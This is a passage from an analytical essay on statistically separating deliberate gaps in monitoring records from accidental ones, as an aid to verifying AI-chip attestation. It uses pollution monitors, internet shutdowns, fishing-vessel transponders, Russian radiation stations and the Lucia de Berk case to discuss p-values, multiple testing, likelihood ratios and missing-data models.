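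*What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring* (Mu, Rubin and Zou, 2021) compared the dates of missing data with the dates of local pollution alerts. It begins with a monitor in Jersey City that stopped for 13 days in September 2013, during a huge traffic jam that political aides had deliberately caused at a nearby bridge. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) blamed an equipment malfunction. For 21 alerts between 2007 and 2014, Mu and colleagues calculated the share of scheduled days on which the monitor produced data. In the seven days centred on an alert, this share was 10 percentage points below its usual 88%. On the day of the alert it was 28 points lower.

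To build a null model, the researchers moved the 21 alerts to random dates at least a month from the real ones, recalculated the difference, and repeated this 5,000 times. Only 1.4% of the random sets gave a difference at least as large as the actual difference, in either direction. This method does not require a failure rate and, like the self-controlled method for chips, compares an unreliable monitor only with itself.

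Mu and colleagues then ran the same test on 1,359 monitors in 167 counties, and 11.7% had a p-value of 0.05 or less. That is about 159 monitors. Chance alone would produce about 68, so up to about two in five could be false alarms. They also used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged monitors. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest *k* for which the *k*-th p-value is at most 0.05 × *k*/1,359, and flags the first *k* monitors. A verifier with hundreds of sites could use the same procedure.

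The stronger evidence of intent came from facts the test had not used. The flagged monitors were concentrated in certain cities. The test flagged 23 of 86 monitors in the Phoenix area, but very few of the many monitors in Chicago and Philadelphia. Monitors in counties that violated federal limits were also 6.6 percentage points more likely to be flagged.

Mu and colleagues also used readings from monitors within 20 miles to estimate what the fine-particle monitors would have recorded on the missing days. At the flagged monitors, estimated pollution was above the level of the annual limit on about 23% of the missing days, and high levels were more common on those days than on days with data. There was no such difference at the monitors that were not flagged. A second set of estimates, based partly on satellite data, gave almost the same result.

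None of this is a confirmed case of tampering. EPA officials told Mu and colleagues that local agencies might be taking monitors offline for maintenance to prepare for an expected pollution episode, which would also explain why data often started to go missing a few days before an alert. Mu and colleagues found that weather could not predict which days were missing, but this does not rule out maintenance. Some carbon monoxide monitors were probably flagged because they shut down every year at the end of the season. A stricter test, which required the share of days with data to recover after the alert, removed this pattern.

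Regulators can also penalize gaps without proving intent. Under the US Acid Rain Program, if a power plant's sulphur dioxide record is less than 90% complete, each missing hour is assigned the highest value from the previous 720 hours. A verifier could similarly count every unattested chip-hour as prohibited computing. Ordinary gaps leave only about 0.05% of the invented cluster's chip-hours unattested, so an honest operator would lose little.

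A record without gaps can still be manipulated, however. Fisman, Wang and Ye (2026), in *Strategic Capture of Monitors*, studied a Chinese reform that transferred pollution stations from local governments to outside firms. Local governments then began to buy more services from the firms that monitored them. Slides for the paper report that measured fine-particle pollution fell by 6% after such purchases, with no change in satellite measurements. A test for missing data would not flag those stations.

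### Internet shutdowns and ordinary outages

A country may lose its internet connection because its government ordered a shutdown or because a cable broke. *Destination Unreachable* (Bischof, Pitcher and colleagues, 2023) compares 219 national shutdowns in 35 countries with 714 spontaneous outages in 150 countries, all between January 2018 and August 2021.

Most of the data came from Internet Outage Detection and Analysis (IODA), a project that monitors connectivity through three signals: the routes that networks announce to each other, replies to test messages, and stray traffic that reaches a block of monitored addresses. Staff recorded an outage if at least two signals dropped together, or if one dropped and an outside source confirmed it. They also checked unrelated countries for the same drop, because a shared drop would have meant IODA's own equipment was at fault.

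Bischof and colleagues compared deliberate outages with spontaneous ones rather than with a mathematical model of natural outages, and the two groups looked very different.

| Feature | Shutdowns | Spontaneous outages |
|---|---|---|
| Median duration | 5.5 hours | 2 hours |
| Lasted exactly 4.5, 5.5, 8 or 10 hours | 45% | Less than 1% |
| Began on the hour or half hour (universal time) | 87.4% | 39.6% |
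| Median interval between starts in the same country | 1 day | 39 days |
| Began exactly 1, 2, 3 or 4 days after the previous one | 67.7% | 0.17% |
| Visible in all three signals | 94.5% | 55.3% |

Converting the start times from universal to local time raised the share of shutdowns that began exactly on the hour from 47% to 74%. It did not noticeably change the share for spontaneous outages, as one would expect if cable breaks don't depend on clock time.

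Political events also helped distinguish shutdowns from spontaneous outages. The chance of a shutdown was 1.6% on election days and 0.1% on other days, while the chance of a spontaneous outage was 0.3% on election days and 0.2% on other days. A disruption on an ordinary day is therefore about twice as likely to be an outage as a shutdown, but on an election day it is about five times as likely to be a shutdown. Shutdowns occurred on 29% of days with a coup, though the data include only seven coups. A country's type of government was less useful for telling the two apart, because countries with spontaneous outages also tended to be poorer and less democratic than countries with neither.

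Bischof and colleagues counted an event as a shutdown if it matched an entry on a list kept by Access Now, a digital rights organisation, or if they had identified it as one themselves, partly from news reports. They counted everything else as spontaneous, including any shutdown that nobody had reported. This labelling could exaggerate the link with politics, because journalists probably pay more attention to outages during elections. The start times and durations are less affected because they come from IODA's measurements.

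The 182 shutdowns in IODA's data are also not all independent examples, since 143 took place in Myanmar, Syria or Iraq. Myanmar cut its connection every night at midnight for part of 2021, and Syria did so at 2 or 4 in the morning during school exams. Much of the table therefore describes the routines of a few governments, and a one-off shutdown at 10:07 would not fit the pattern. Bischof and colleagues acknowledge that their findings could help censors avoid detection.

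In a later summary, *First Interdisciplinary, Longitudinal Study of Internet Shutdowns and Outages*, Bischof announced plans for a "Shutdown Indicator" based on the data. The features could not simply be reused for chips, because data-centre staff also schedule maintenance on the hour and repeat it at fixed intervals. A round starting time would therefore show that somebody had planned a gap, but not that they were hiding something.

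### Fishing vessels that disappear from the map

Many fishing vessels carry an automatic identification system (AIS) transponder, which broadcasts their identity and position and was originally meant to prevent collisions. Satellites pick up the signals far from land. Crews can switch the transponder off, but signals also disappear when too many ships transmit at once or when few satellites are overhead.

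Welch, Clavelle and colleagues (2022), in *Hot spots of unseen fishing vessels*, analysed 3.7 billion messages from fishing vessels between 2017 and 2019. They first discarded the gaps that were hardest to interpret, including those within 50 nautical miles of shore, where signals interfere, and those shorter than 12 hours, which could come from changes in satellite coverage. They also mapped how many messages satellites normally received from each area and kept only areas with more than 10 per vessel per day.

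The final rule classified a gap as deliberate if satellites had received at least 14 positions from the vessel in the 12 hours before it, because the signal from a vessel that has been transmitting clearly in an area with good reception should not suddenly stop. However, a transponder failure would produce the same kind of gap.

Welch and colleagues chose this rule by testing many versions on a labelled set of deliberate gaps drawn from the data of exactEarth, a satellite company. They reported a precision of 0.86, meaning that 86% of the gaps the rule flagged were deliberate. The false-positive rate, the share of other gaps that it flagged by mistake, was 3.72%. They also reported a combined score, F₀.₅, which gives more weight to precision than to recall, the share of deliberate gaps that the rule finds:

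F₀.₅ = 1.25 × precision × recall / (0.25 × precision + recall)

With a score of 0.739, this implies a recall of about 47%. The rule therefore seems to miss about half of the deliberate gaps, a tradeoff for keeping false alarms low.

These figures also imply that about a third of the gaps in the test set were deliberate. Precision would be much lower if deliberate gaps were rare. If four of the invented cluster's 390 monthly gaps were deliberate, a rule for chips with the same error rates would flag about two of them, along with 14 ordinary gaps. Its precision would be only about 12%.

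The rule flagged 55,368 suspected cases of deliberate disabling, which hid up to 6% of fishing-vessel activity in the waters studied. The most affected areas included the edges of the waters of Argentina and West African countries, where illegal fishing is a known problem. Disabling was also common where refrigerated cargo ships waited to collect catches at sea.

A deliberate gap may be legal. Off Alaska, US trawlers appeared to switch off their transponders to hide good fishing grounds from competitors, while a separate government system continued to track them. Tuna vessels near West Africa and in the Arabian Sea probably switched theirs off to avoid pirates. In one case, a second transponder attached to the fishing gear stayed on during a gap and showed that the vessel had transferred its catch to a cargo ship, which both ships had permission to do.

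A few gaps are more clearly linked to wrongdoing. The crew of the *Oyang 77* switched off its transponder nine times near Argentina's waters before the coast guard caught the ship and Argentina charged it with fishing there illegally. But Welch and colleagues say they cannot confirm which gaps in their data were illegal.

### The Russian stations after Nyonoksa

On 8 August 2019 an explosion at a military test site near Nyonoksa, in northern Russia, killed five nuclear workers. Over the following days, several Russian stations that detect radioactive particles stopped sending data to the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO). The stations belonged to a global network for detecting secret nuclear tests, which had 294 of its planned 321 stations in place by the end of June 2019, according to CTBTO (2019).

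The Dubna and Kirov stations stopped transmitting on 10 August, and Bilibino and Zalesovo stopped on 13 August. A fifth station, Peleduy, also stopped transmitting. A CTBTO spokesperson told ABC News that the stations had reported "communication and network issues". Analysts suspected that Russia was hiding evidence about the accident, which probably involved a nuclear-powered missile.

The main evidence for intent was the path of the radioactive plume. Dawn's *Global network's nuclear sensors went offline after mystery blast* (2019) reported that a simulation published by the CTBTO's head, Lassina Zerbo, showed the plume reaching Dubna and Kirov on 10 and 11 August. Meduza's *Russian officials have openly acknowledged the country's August 8 nuclear blast* (2019) reported that two other Russian stations, at Ussuriysk and in Kamchatka, were away from the plume and kept working. But Bilibino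 stopped working even though, as The Moscow Times (2019) noted, it also lay outside the simulated plume.

Seven stations, five silent and two working, are too few for a useful test. (Some reports counted six in total.) There are 21 possible pairs of working stations, so even if the plume had reached exactly the five silent stations, the p-value would have been 1 in 21, or about 5%. With Bilibino outside the plume and the other four silent stations inside it, three of the 21 pairs fit at least as well, which gives a p-value of 14%. Analysts also noticed the pattern before anyone had defined a test.

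Pollack (2019), in *Guest Post*, reported the physicist Ferenc Dalnoki-Veress's calculation that five stations were extraordinarily unlikely to stop independently within days of each other. This is a good argument against five separate faults, but not against Russia's explanation of a network problem, which could affect several stations at once. A single network failure would not easily explain why the stations stopped on different dates, though two failures might.

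By 20 August, Peleduy and Bilibino were transmitting again and sending the missing data, according to a post by Zerbo quoted by TASS. Their sensors had evidently kept recording, which is consistent with either a broken connection or an operator cutting it and later restoring it. Late data are still useful if the verifier can check them against other measurements. Jeffrey Lewis, an arms-control expert, told Dawn that the network was too dense for one country to hide an event by withholding data. A chip that stores signed reports during an outage could also send them later, but no neighbouring chip can measure what it was doing.

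Public evidence has not settled whether Russia shut off the stations on purpose. Its deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said sending the data was voluntary and the accident was not a matter for the CTBTO, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Says It Won't Share Rocket Explosion Data as Suspicions Swirl* (2019). On that view, even a deliberate shutdown would not have broken any rules.

### What confirmed examples add

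The four networks gave analysts very different amounts of evidence about the true causes.

| Network | Main sign of intent | Known deliberate gaps | Independent evidence about the silent period |
|---|---|---|---|
| US pollution monitors | Missing data around pollution alerts | None confirmed | Nearby monitors and satellite-based estimates |
| National internet connections | Round times, regular repeats and political events | 182 shutdowns in IODA's data, labelled partly from news reports | Reports from people in the country |
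| Fishing vessels | Sudden silence where reception was good | A labelled test set | Government tracking and, in one case, a second transponder |
| Russian radionuclide stations | Silence as a plume approached | None confirmed | Stations in other countries |

Without confirmed examples of deliberate gaps, a test can measure only how unusual a set of gaps would be under the null model. Confirmed examples also let an analyst measure what share of deliberate gaps and what share of innocent ones have a certain feature. The ratio of these two shares is a likelihood ratio. In the internet data, shutdowns were over 45 times as likely as accidental outages to last exactly 4.5, 5.5, 8 or 10 hours. No such ratio could be calculated in the pollution study, because nobody knew which gaps were deliberate.

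The number of examples needed depends on which error the verifier wants to measure. If a test detects 10 out of 20 confirmed deliberate gaps, its true detection rate could be from about 28% to 72%. Measuring the false-alarm rate requires many more examples because false alarms need to be much rarer than missed detections. If a test raises no false alarms on 100 independent gaps with confirmed innocent causes, its false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3%, or about 12 a month in the invented cluster. To show that the rate was below one a month, the verifier would need about 1,170 innocent gaps with no false alarms. The cluster would have that many gaps in three months, but somebody would have to establish the cause of each one.

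Confirmed cases also tend to come from people who got caught. A test trained on vessels like the *Oyang 77*, which went silent nine times in the same area, may be much worse at detecting a vessel that goes silent only once. An AI chip operator would probably have more technical skill than most fishing crews and could read the published tests.

Chip attestation lacks confirmed examples and most of the outside evidence that analysts used for other networks. Election dates are public and pollution alerts go out before the event, so nobody can change them afterwards to fit a gap, as an operator could with a workload log. Neighbouring pollution monitors also measure much of the same air, whereas a working chip provides almost no information about what a silent one is computing. However, signed restart counts and logs give attestation one advantage over these networks, because they make a false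 account harder to construct.

A verifier could create some of the missing examples. An operator who agreed to take part could disconnect chips by several methods, on dates known only to the operator and a third party, while ordinary faults continued. The verifier would then try to identify the staged gaps from the records alone. Inspectors could examine failed chips and repair records to confirm which other gaps had innocent causes. The exercise would measure the test's error rates for those methods at that site. It would not show how a real evader behaves, because staff who stage a gap have nothing to lose if the verifier detects it.

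## What an anomalous result proves

When a site fails one of these tests, its pattern of missing attestations fits the null model poorly. The operator may have tampered, an honest operator may have had an unlucky month, or the null model may describe ordinary faults incorrectly. A small p-value makes bad luck a poor explanation, but it doesn't distinguish tampering from an incorrect model.

Investigators of suspicious hospital deaths face the same problem and have made serious mistakes. In a report for the Royal Statistical Society, *Healthcare serial killer or coincidence?*, Green, Gill and colleagues (2022) warn that investigators who consider only coincidence and misconduct will treat any evidence against coincidence as evidence of misconduct. In Toronto, a nurse came under suspicion for a cluster of baby deaths that a new latex in feeding tubes and bottles may have caused. On an English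 neonatal ward, deaths rose on the date the hospital changed its milk formula supplier.

The people who know most about other causes may have reasons not to mention them. Green and colleagues note that hospital managers may find it easier to blame one employee than their own staffing decisions. A chip manufacturer that runs a monitoring service would have a similar conflict of interest if the possible explanations were tampering and a defect in its chips.

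Even when the null model is right, a p-value gives only the probability of evidence at least this extreme if the operator is innocent, not the probability that the operator is innocent given the evidence. In the invented cluster, an innocent operator's pod that averages 3.9 gaps a month has a probability of about 0.0007 of having 12 or more. Lawyers call it the prosecutor's fallacy to conclude from this that the operator of a pod with 12 gaps is 99.93% likely to have tampered.

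### Ten false alarms a month

If a verifier runs four tests a month on each of 50 sites, all at the 5% level, and no operator tampers, those 200 tests will produce an average of ten false alarms a month.

The average is ten alarms a month even if the four tests are related, but dependence changes how many sites those alarms are spread across. If the tests were independent, about nine of the 50 sites would fail at least one of them each month. If the tests always agreed, only two or three sites would fail, but each would fail all four and look much more suspicious.

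Tests on the same gaps will usually be partly dependent. For example, if a single switch failure silences a whole pod during a training run, the dispersion, scan, Knox and timing tests may all give anomalous results.

The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 200 tests and a 5% level, each test needs a p-value below 0.00025. The chance of any false alarm in a month is then at most 5%, however the tests are related. But a deliberate excess of missing attestations that a single test would detect 90% of the time at the 5% level is detected only about 29% of the time at the stricter level.

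The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure from the pollution study is less strict, which suits a verifier who is choosing sites to inspect and can tolerate some wasted visits. Its usual guarantee requires the tests to be independent or positively related.

Bonferroni's correction is stricter than necessary when tests overlap heavily. The verifier can allow for the overlap at one site by simulation:

1. Generate a month of gaps from the null model, including failures of shared equipment.
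2. Run all four tests on those gaps and record the smallest p-value.
3. Repeat this several thousand times.
4. Find the share of simulated months whose smallest p-value is at least as low as the real one.

The threshold for each of the four tests stays close to 5% if the tests nearly duplicate each other, and falls to about 1.3% if they are independent. The verifier still has to correct for the 50 sites.

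These corrections account only for the tests the verifier reports. Three time windows, two merging rules and the option to adjust for load give 12 versions of a single test. A verifier who tries them all and keeps the most striking result has a false-alarm rate well above 5%, even without meaning to cheat.

The verifier should therefore write down the tests, windows and thresholds before seeing the data. An operator who read this plan might use it to avoid detection, so the verifier can keep the plan secret and publish only a hash of it. When the plan is later released, anyone can use the hash to check that it has not changed. If the verifier thinks of a new test after seeing the data, it should run that test on the next month's gaps.

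### The conviction of Lucia de Berk

Dutch police arrested the nurse Lucia de Berk in December 2001. A court in The Hague sentenced her to life imprisonment on 24 March 2003, according to *On the (ab)use of statistics in the legal case against the nurse* (Meester, Collins and colleagues, 2008). An appeal court convicted her in 2004 of seven murders and three attempted murders. Henk Elffers, a law psychologist who provided the statistical evidence, calculated that if only chance was at work, the probability of her being present at so many deaths and resuscitations was one in 342 million.

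In *Elementary Statistics on Trial (the case of Lucia de Berk)*, Gill, Groeneboom and de Jong (2010) criticized Elffers's calculation, which assumed that every shift carried the same risk of an incident, whichever nurse was on duty, and that incidents were independent. Gill also co-wrote the Royal Statistical Society's report.

On the children's ward where the suspicion began, all eight incidents in 1,029 shifts happened during de Berk's 142 shifts. Under Elffers's model, the probability of this is about one in nine million. He multiplied it by 27, the number of nurses on the ward, because she had first come under suspicion through the same data. The result was about one in 335,000. For two wards at another hospital, the same model gives about one in 73 and one in 14. Elffers then multiplied the three results.

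Multiplying p-values makes ordinary results look rare. Three p-values of 0.5 are unremarkable, but their product is 0.125. As Gill and colleagues point out, the method makes nurses who have worked in several hospitals more likely to be accused. Fisher's method, the standard way to combine independent p-values, would have combined Elffers's three into a p-value of about one in 1.6 million. Even Fisher's method would be wrong for four tests on the same gaps, because those p-values are not independent.

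Allowing for differences between nurses made a larger change. De Berk worked 201 of the 1,734 shifts on the three wards, and 14 of the 27 incidents happened during her shifts. At the average rate, she would have had about 3.1.

| Calculation | Probability of 14 or more incidents |
|---|---|
| Three p-values multiplied, as in court | 1 in 342 million |
| Wards combined, fixed total of 27 incidents, nurses alike | 1 in 3.8 million |
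| Poisson counts, nurses alike | 1 in 180,000 |
| Negative binomial with κ = 3.9 | 1 in 700 |
| Negative binomial with κ = 1 | 1 in 49 |

The last row is the result Gill and colleagues published. The third and fourth rows come from applying the invented pods' models to the same data.

Other published figures differ. The version Gill and colleagues published in the magazine *Chance* gives one in 46, because it lists 336 shifts instead of 366 for one ward. Green and colleagues say the probability may have been as high as one in 25.

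The differences between nurses are quite large in the model by Gill and colleagues, who call them modest. For two nurses picked at random, there is a two-thirds chance that one has at least twice the other's incident rate. Nobody had measured how much nurses really differ, so one in 49 is not a reliable estimate either. The court had no way to know which row of the table was closest to the truth.

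The data were also unreliable. Witnesses relied partly on memory and knew whom the investigators suspected. If they forgot one incident from the 887 children's ward shifts that de Berk did not work, the figure of one in nine million becomes one in 1.1 million. If they forgot eight, it becomes one in 1,900. According to *Statistical issues in Serial Killer Nurse cases* (2021), several medical experts classified incidents as suspicious because she had been there.

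An engineer who sorts attestation gaps into explained and unexplained ones could make the same mistake at a site already under suspicion. Green and colleagues recommend blinding, which here would mean showing the engineer the logs without the site's name or any test results.

Although the appeal court said its verdict did not rest on statistics, it required convincing proof of only one or two murders. It accepted the rest because so many incidents during one nurse's shifts seemed very improbable. A verifier could reason the same way, proving that one gap was deliberate and then treating every unexplained gap at the site as deliberate.

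The judges asked de Berk to explain the deaths, and she could not. Independent experts later found many possible causes the investigation had missed. An honest operator may likewise be unable to explain a cluster of missing attestations.

Medical evidence finally cleared her. *Statistical issues in Serial Killer Nurse cases* attributes her exoneration mainly to the collapse of the poisoning evidence in the case that had started the investigation. A court acquitted her in 2010.

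Statistics can still be a good reason to start an investigation. Colleagues of the English doctor Harold Shipman noticed that unusually many of his patients were dying. The first police inquiry, in 1998, found too little evidence for charges. Police later found altered wills and falsified medical records, and a court convicted him of 15 murders. A judge acquitted the American nurse Jane Bolding after a trial in which the prosecution had little evidence besides statistics, including a claim that so many cardiac arrests would happen by chance only once in 100 trillion times.

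### Likelihood ratios and prior odds

Green and colleagues estimate the odds that any particular medical worker is a serial killer, before any evidence, at around one in millions. Even a cluster of deaths that is a million times more probable under murder than under chance may therefore leave chance as the better explanation. The reasoning follows Bayes' rule:

odds of tampering after the data = likelihood ratio × odds of tampering before the data

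Prior odds are the odds before seeing the data. The likelihood ratio compares how probable the data are under tampering with how probable they are under faults alone, so the verifier has to state what tampering would look like, which a p-value does not require.

Suppose the verifier picked a pod in advance and it had exactly 12 gaps, where faults cause 3.9 on average. If the operator made exactly four of the gaps, faults have to account for only eight. Under the Poisson model the likelihood ratio is

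P(8) / P(12) = (12 × 11 × 10 × 9) / 3.9⁴ ≈ 51

or roughly 50. With prior odds of 1 to 200, the odds after the data are 50/200, or 1 to 4. The probability of tampering is 20%.

Counting pods gives the same answer. Operators would have tampered with 100 of 20,100 such pods, and about 2.7 of those 100 would have exactly 12 gaps. About 10.5 of the 20,000 untampered pods would also have exactly 12. Roughly four out of five pods with 12 gaps would therefore be untampered, although the p-value is only 0.0007.

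The result depends heavily on the prior odds.

| Prior odds of tampering | Probability with a ratio of 5 | With a ratio of 50 | With a ratio of 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 20 | 20% | 71% | 96% |
| 1 to 200 | 2.4% | 20% | 71% |
| 1 to 2,000 | 0.2% | 2.4% | 20% |

It depends just as much on the assumed form of tampering and on the failure model. The next table uses the same 12 gaps and the same prior odds of 1 to 200. The negative binomial columns use the baseline from the trusted sites, with κ = 3.9.

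| Deliberate gaps assumed | Ratio, Poisson | Probability of tampering | Ratio, negative binomial | Probability of tampering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.1 | 1.5% | 1.6 | 0.8% |
| 4 | 51 | 20% | 6.0 | 2.9% |
| 8 | 373 | 65% | 21 | 10% |
| 12 | 39 | 16% | 10 | 5% |
| 20 | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0% |

Under the Poisson model, a verifier who expects eight deliberate gaps would think tampering more likely than not. One who expects 20 would rule out tampering, since the pod had only 12 gaps. Allowing for ordinary differences between pods reduces the 20% to about 3%.

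The verifier does not know how many gaps an operator would make, so it has to average the ratio over the possibilities. If every number from 1 to 12 is equally likely, the average ratio under the Poisson model is about 159 and the probability of tampering is 44%. Widening the range to 1 to 100 lowers the average ratio to 19 and the probability to 9%. The verifier must choose the range before seeing the data, because stopping at 12 because the pod had 12 gaps would inflate the result.

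The same averaging corrects for searching across many pods. Suppose the verifier thinks an operator would add four gaps to one pod but has no idea which of the 100. If one pod has 12 gaps and the rest look ordinary, the ratio for the whole site is only about 1.5, because that pod's gaps support only one of the 100 versions of the tampering model.

When a test reports only pass or fail, a fail still has a likelihood ratio, which is the test's power divided by its false-alarm rate. With 90% power at the 5% level, the ratio is 18, which turns prior odds of 1 to 200 into an 8% probability of tampering. At the Bonferroni level for 200 tests, 0.025%, the power is only 29%, but the ratio rises to about 1,160 and the probability to 85%. The 85% figure holds only if the model of random failures is accurate for very rare events. If an error in that model raises the real false-alarm rate to 0.5%, the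 ratio drops to 58 and the probability to 22%.

### Should a verifier use priors?

Any decision to inspect or punish depends on an assumption about how common tampering is. Stating the prior odds lets others challenge them. If tampering is rare, using them also protects honest operators from the prosecutor's fallacy. Bayes' rule also combines missing attestations consistently with other evidence, such as a shipping record.

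But nobody knows what the prior odds for chips should be, whereas researchers can at least count the medical workers whom courts have convicted of killing patients. The estimated scale of chip smuggling into China suggests that diversion is much more common than murder by nurses, but it doesn't show what share of monitored operators divert chips.

Priors can also be unfair. Two operators with identical gaps would receive different verdicts if one was based in a country the verifier distrusted. That could make an agreement between states unworkable. Suspicion can also count twice, once when an analyst decides which gaps look deliberate and again when the verifier sets the prior odds.

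Even with a stated prior, the test needs a model of tampering. Gill and colleagues thought there were good arguments for a low prior probability that any particular nurse was a killer, but that it was harder to say how many incidents a guilty nurse would have had, since some of the deaths would have been natural anyway. Explaining the method to a court might be even harder. Meester and colleagues, two of whom were expert witnesses for the defence, discuss several alternatives, including a Bayesian analysis by the econometrician De Vos. They conclude that the question of how to use statistics in such a case has no well-defined answer.

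It is probably best for the analyst to report the likelihood ratio for several forms of tampering specified in advance, and for the body that decides on inspections or penalties to set the prior odds. The analyst can also report the prior odds needed for a given conclusion. With a ratio of 50, tampering is more likely than not only if the prior odds were better than 1 to 50. A 20% probability of tampering could justify an inspection, since about one in five such inspections would find it, but is far too low to justify a penalty.

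### Two models that fit equally well

More data of the same kind will not always settle whether tampering or hardware failure caused the missing attestations. Statisticians call data missing at random if the chance that a value is missing depends only on information in the record, such as a chip's age or declared load. Data are missing not at random if that chance also depends on what the missing value would have shown. In *Every missingness not at random model has a missingness at random counterpart*, Molenberghs, Beunckens and colleagues (2008) proved that for any missing-not-at-random model, there is a missing-at-random model that fits the observed data exactly as well.

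Suppose an inspector collects signed work logs from 1,000 similar chips. Of these, 891 show only declared work, nine show undeclared work, and 100 have reset to zero.

| | Missing at random | Missing not at random |
|---|---|---|
| Chips that did undeclared work | 1% | 10.9% |
| Chance of a reset after declared work | 10% | 0% |
| Chance of a reset after undeclared work | 10% | 92% |
| Predicted logs with only declared work | 891 | 891 |
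| Predicted logs with undeclared work | 9 | 9 |
| Predicted reset logs | 100 | 100 |
| Reset logs that hid undeclared work | 1 | 100 |

Both models predict exactly what the inspector found, so the likelihood ratio between them is 1, and it would still be 1 with a million chips in the same proportions. Yet almost every reset log has an innocent cause in one model, while every one of them conceals undeclared work in the other.

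The proof splits any fitted model into two factors:

P(observed, hidden, pattern) = P(observed, pattern) × P(hidden | observed, pattern)

The pattern records which values are missing. The data can test only the first factor, because nobody has seen the hidden values. Molenberghs and colleagues build the counterpart by keeping the first factor and replacing the second. In a simple case like this one, they give the hidden values the same distribution as the visible values of comparable chips. The replacement leaves the fit unchanged because the probabilities of all possible hidden values add up to 1.

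Under the theorem, a verifier can still reject some failure models, such as a Poisson model, because the record shows when and where gaps occurred. But any tampering model that fits better has a counterpart in which gaps depend only on recorded facts. The counterpart may look strange if, for instance, it requires nodes with fast connections to fail together whenever a large job runs. A verifier who dismisses it is relying on engineering knowledge from outside the data.

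Tampering is also different from data being missing not at random. An operator who disconnects chips on a fixed schedule, regardless of what the chips are running, creates deliberate gaps, but the attestations are still missing at random. An undeclared job can overheat a chip and cause an accidental gap in which the attestations are missing not at random.

Molenberghs and colleagues illustrate the result with a survey of 2,074 Slovenians, taken a month before the country's 1990 vote on independence. The researchers wanted to estimate the share who would turn out and vote yes, but many people answered "don't know". Nine models, most of which treated these answers as missing not at random, gave estimates from 74.1% to 89.2%. Four of the models fitted the data perfectly, and their missing-at-random counterparts all gave 89.2%. The actual share was 88.5%.

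Molenberghs and colleagues take this as support for starting with models that assume data are missing at random. That may be sensible for opinion surveys, but an operator who erases a log usually has much more to hide than a voter who says "don't know". It is more useful for a verifier to know that the vote showed which estimates were good, while the quality of the fit did not.

Without such a benchmark, the verifier can still calculate bounds. The share of chips that did undeclared work is 0.9% if none of the 100 chips with reset logs did any, and 10.9% if all of them did. The same approach gives a range of 69.4% to 90.4% for the Slovenian survey. Bounds are most useful when little data is missing, as in the invented cluster, where ordinary gaps leave 0.05% of chip-hours unattested.

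### Facts that can break the tie

A verifier can sometimes create the missing benchmark by choosing when to ask for data. If challenges come every hour on the hour, an operator can run altered firmware for 50 minutes and restore the approved version before the next one. If they instead arrive at random, once an hour on average, a hidden six-hour session has only a 0.25% chance of going unchallenged. An operator challenged during the session must leave a gap or risk sending a signed report of the altered firmware. A half-hour session would still go unchallenged 61% of the time.

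The verifier can also test for tampering without a failure model by requesting chips' work logs at secret, random times and having each chip sign the time since its last reset. Ordinary faults don't depend on when a request is coming, so resets should be about as common in the hour before a request as in the hour after. If 40 resets fall within an hour of a request and 30 of them come afterwards, the probability of at least that many by chance is about one in 900. Handling the request might itself crash some chips, but the verifier can check this with dummy requests that demand the same work and reveal nothing, provided the operator cannot tell them from real ones.

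Readings from an independent power meter can help check an operator's claim that silent nodes were off for repair. Suppose, using invented rates, that the meter shows heavy power use in 90% of cases where the operator tampered and made this claim, and in 2% of honest cases, perhaps because staff were testing repaired nodes. Heavy power use then has a likelihood ratio of 45 and raises the earlier 20% probability of tampering to 92%. If the meter doesn't show heavy use, the probability falls to 2.5%. This calculation assumes that the power reading is independent of the number of gaps, both among tampering cases and among honest ones.

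When a chip has stopped reporting for good, the verifier can ask to see it. If the operator produces the chip and its identity matches the certificate or the manufacturer's records, nobody has diverted it. The verifier does not need to inspect every silent chip. If ten of 100 silent chips are no longer in the building, a random sample of 20 has a 90% chance of including at least one of the ten. The verifier has to choose the sample, because an operator would offer the chips that are still there.

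Finding a dead chip rules out diversion, but not earlier misuse. An operator could run a hidden job on a chip and then destroy it, and an inspector might not be able to tell deliberate damage from a natural fault. Forensic tests also have error rates. Green and colleagues describe a nurse who received a life sentence partly because a patient's body contained more potassium than a pathologist had predicted. The prediction came from an unrepresentative sample and had no margin of error. A proper analysis put the measurement within the normal range, and a second court acquitted her. Inspectors likewise need to know how often chips that failed naturally look like sabotaged ones before they call a burnt-out chip sabotage.
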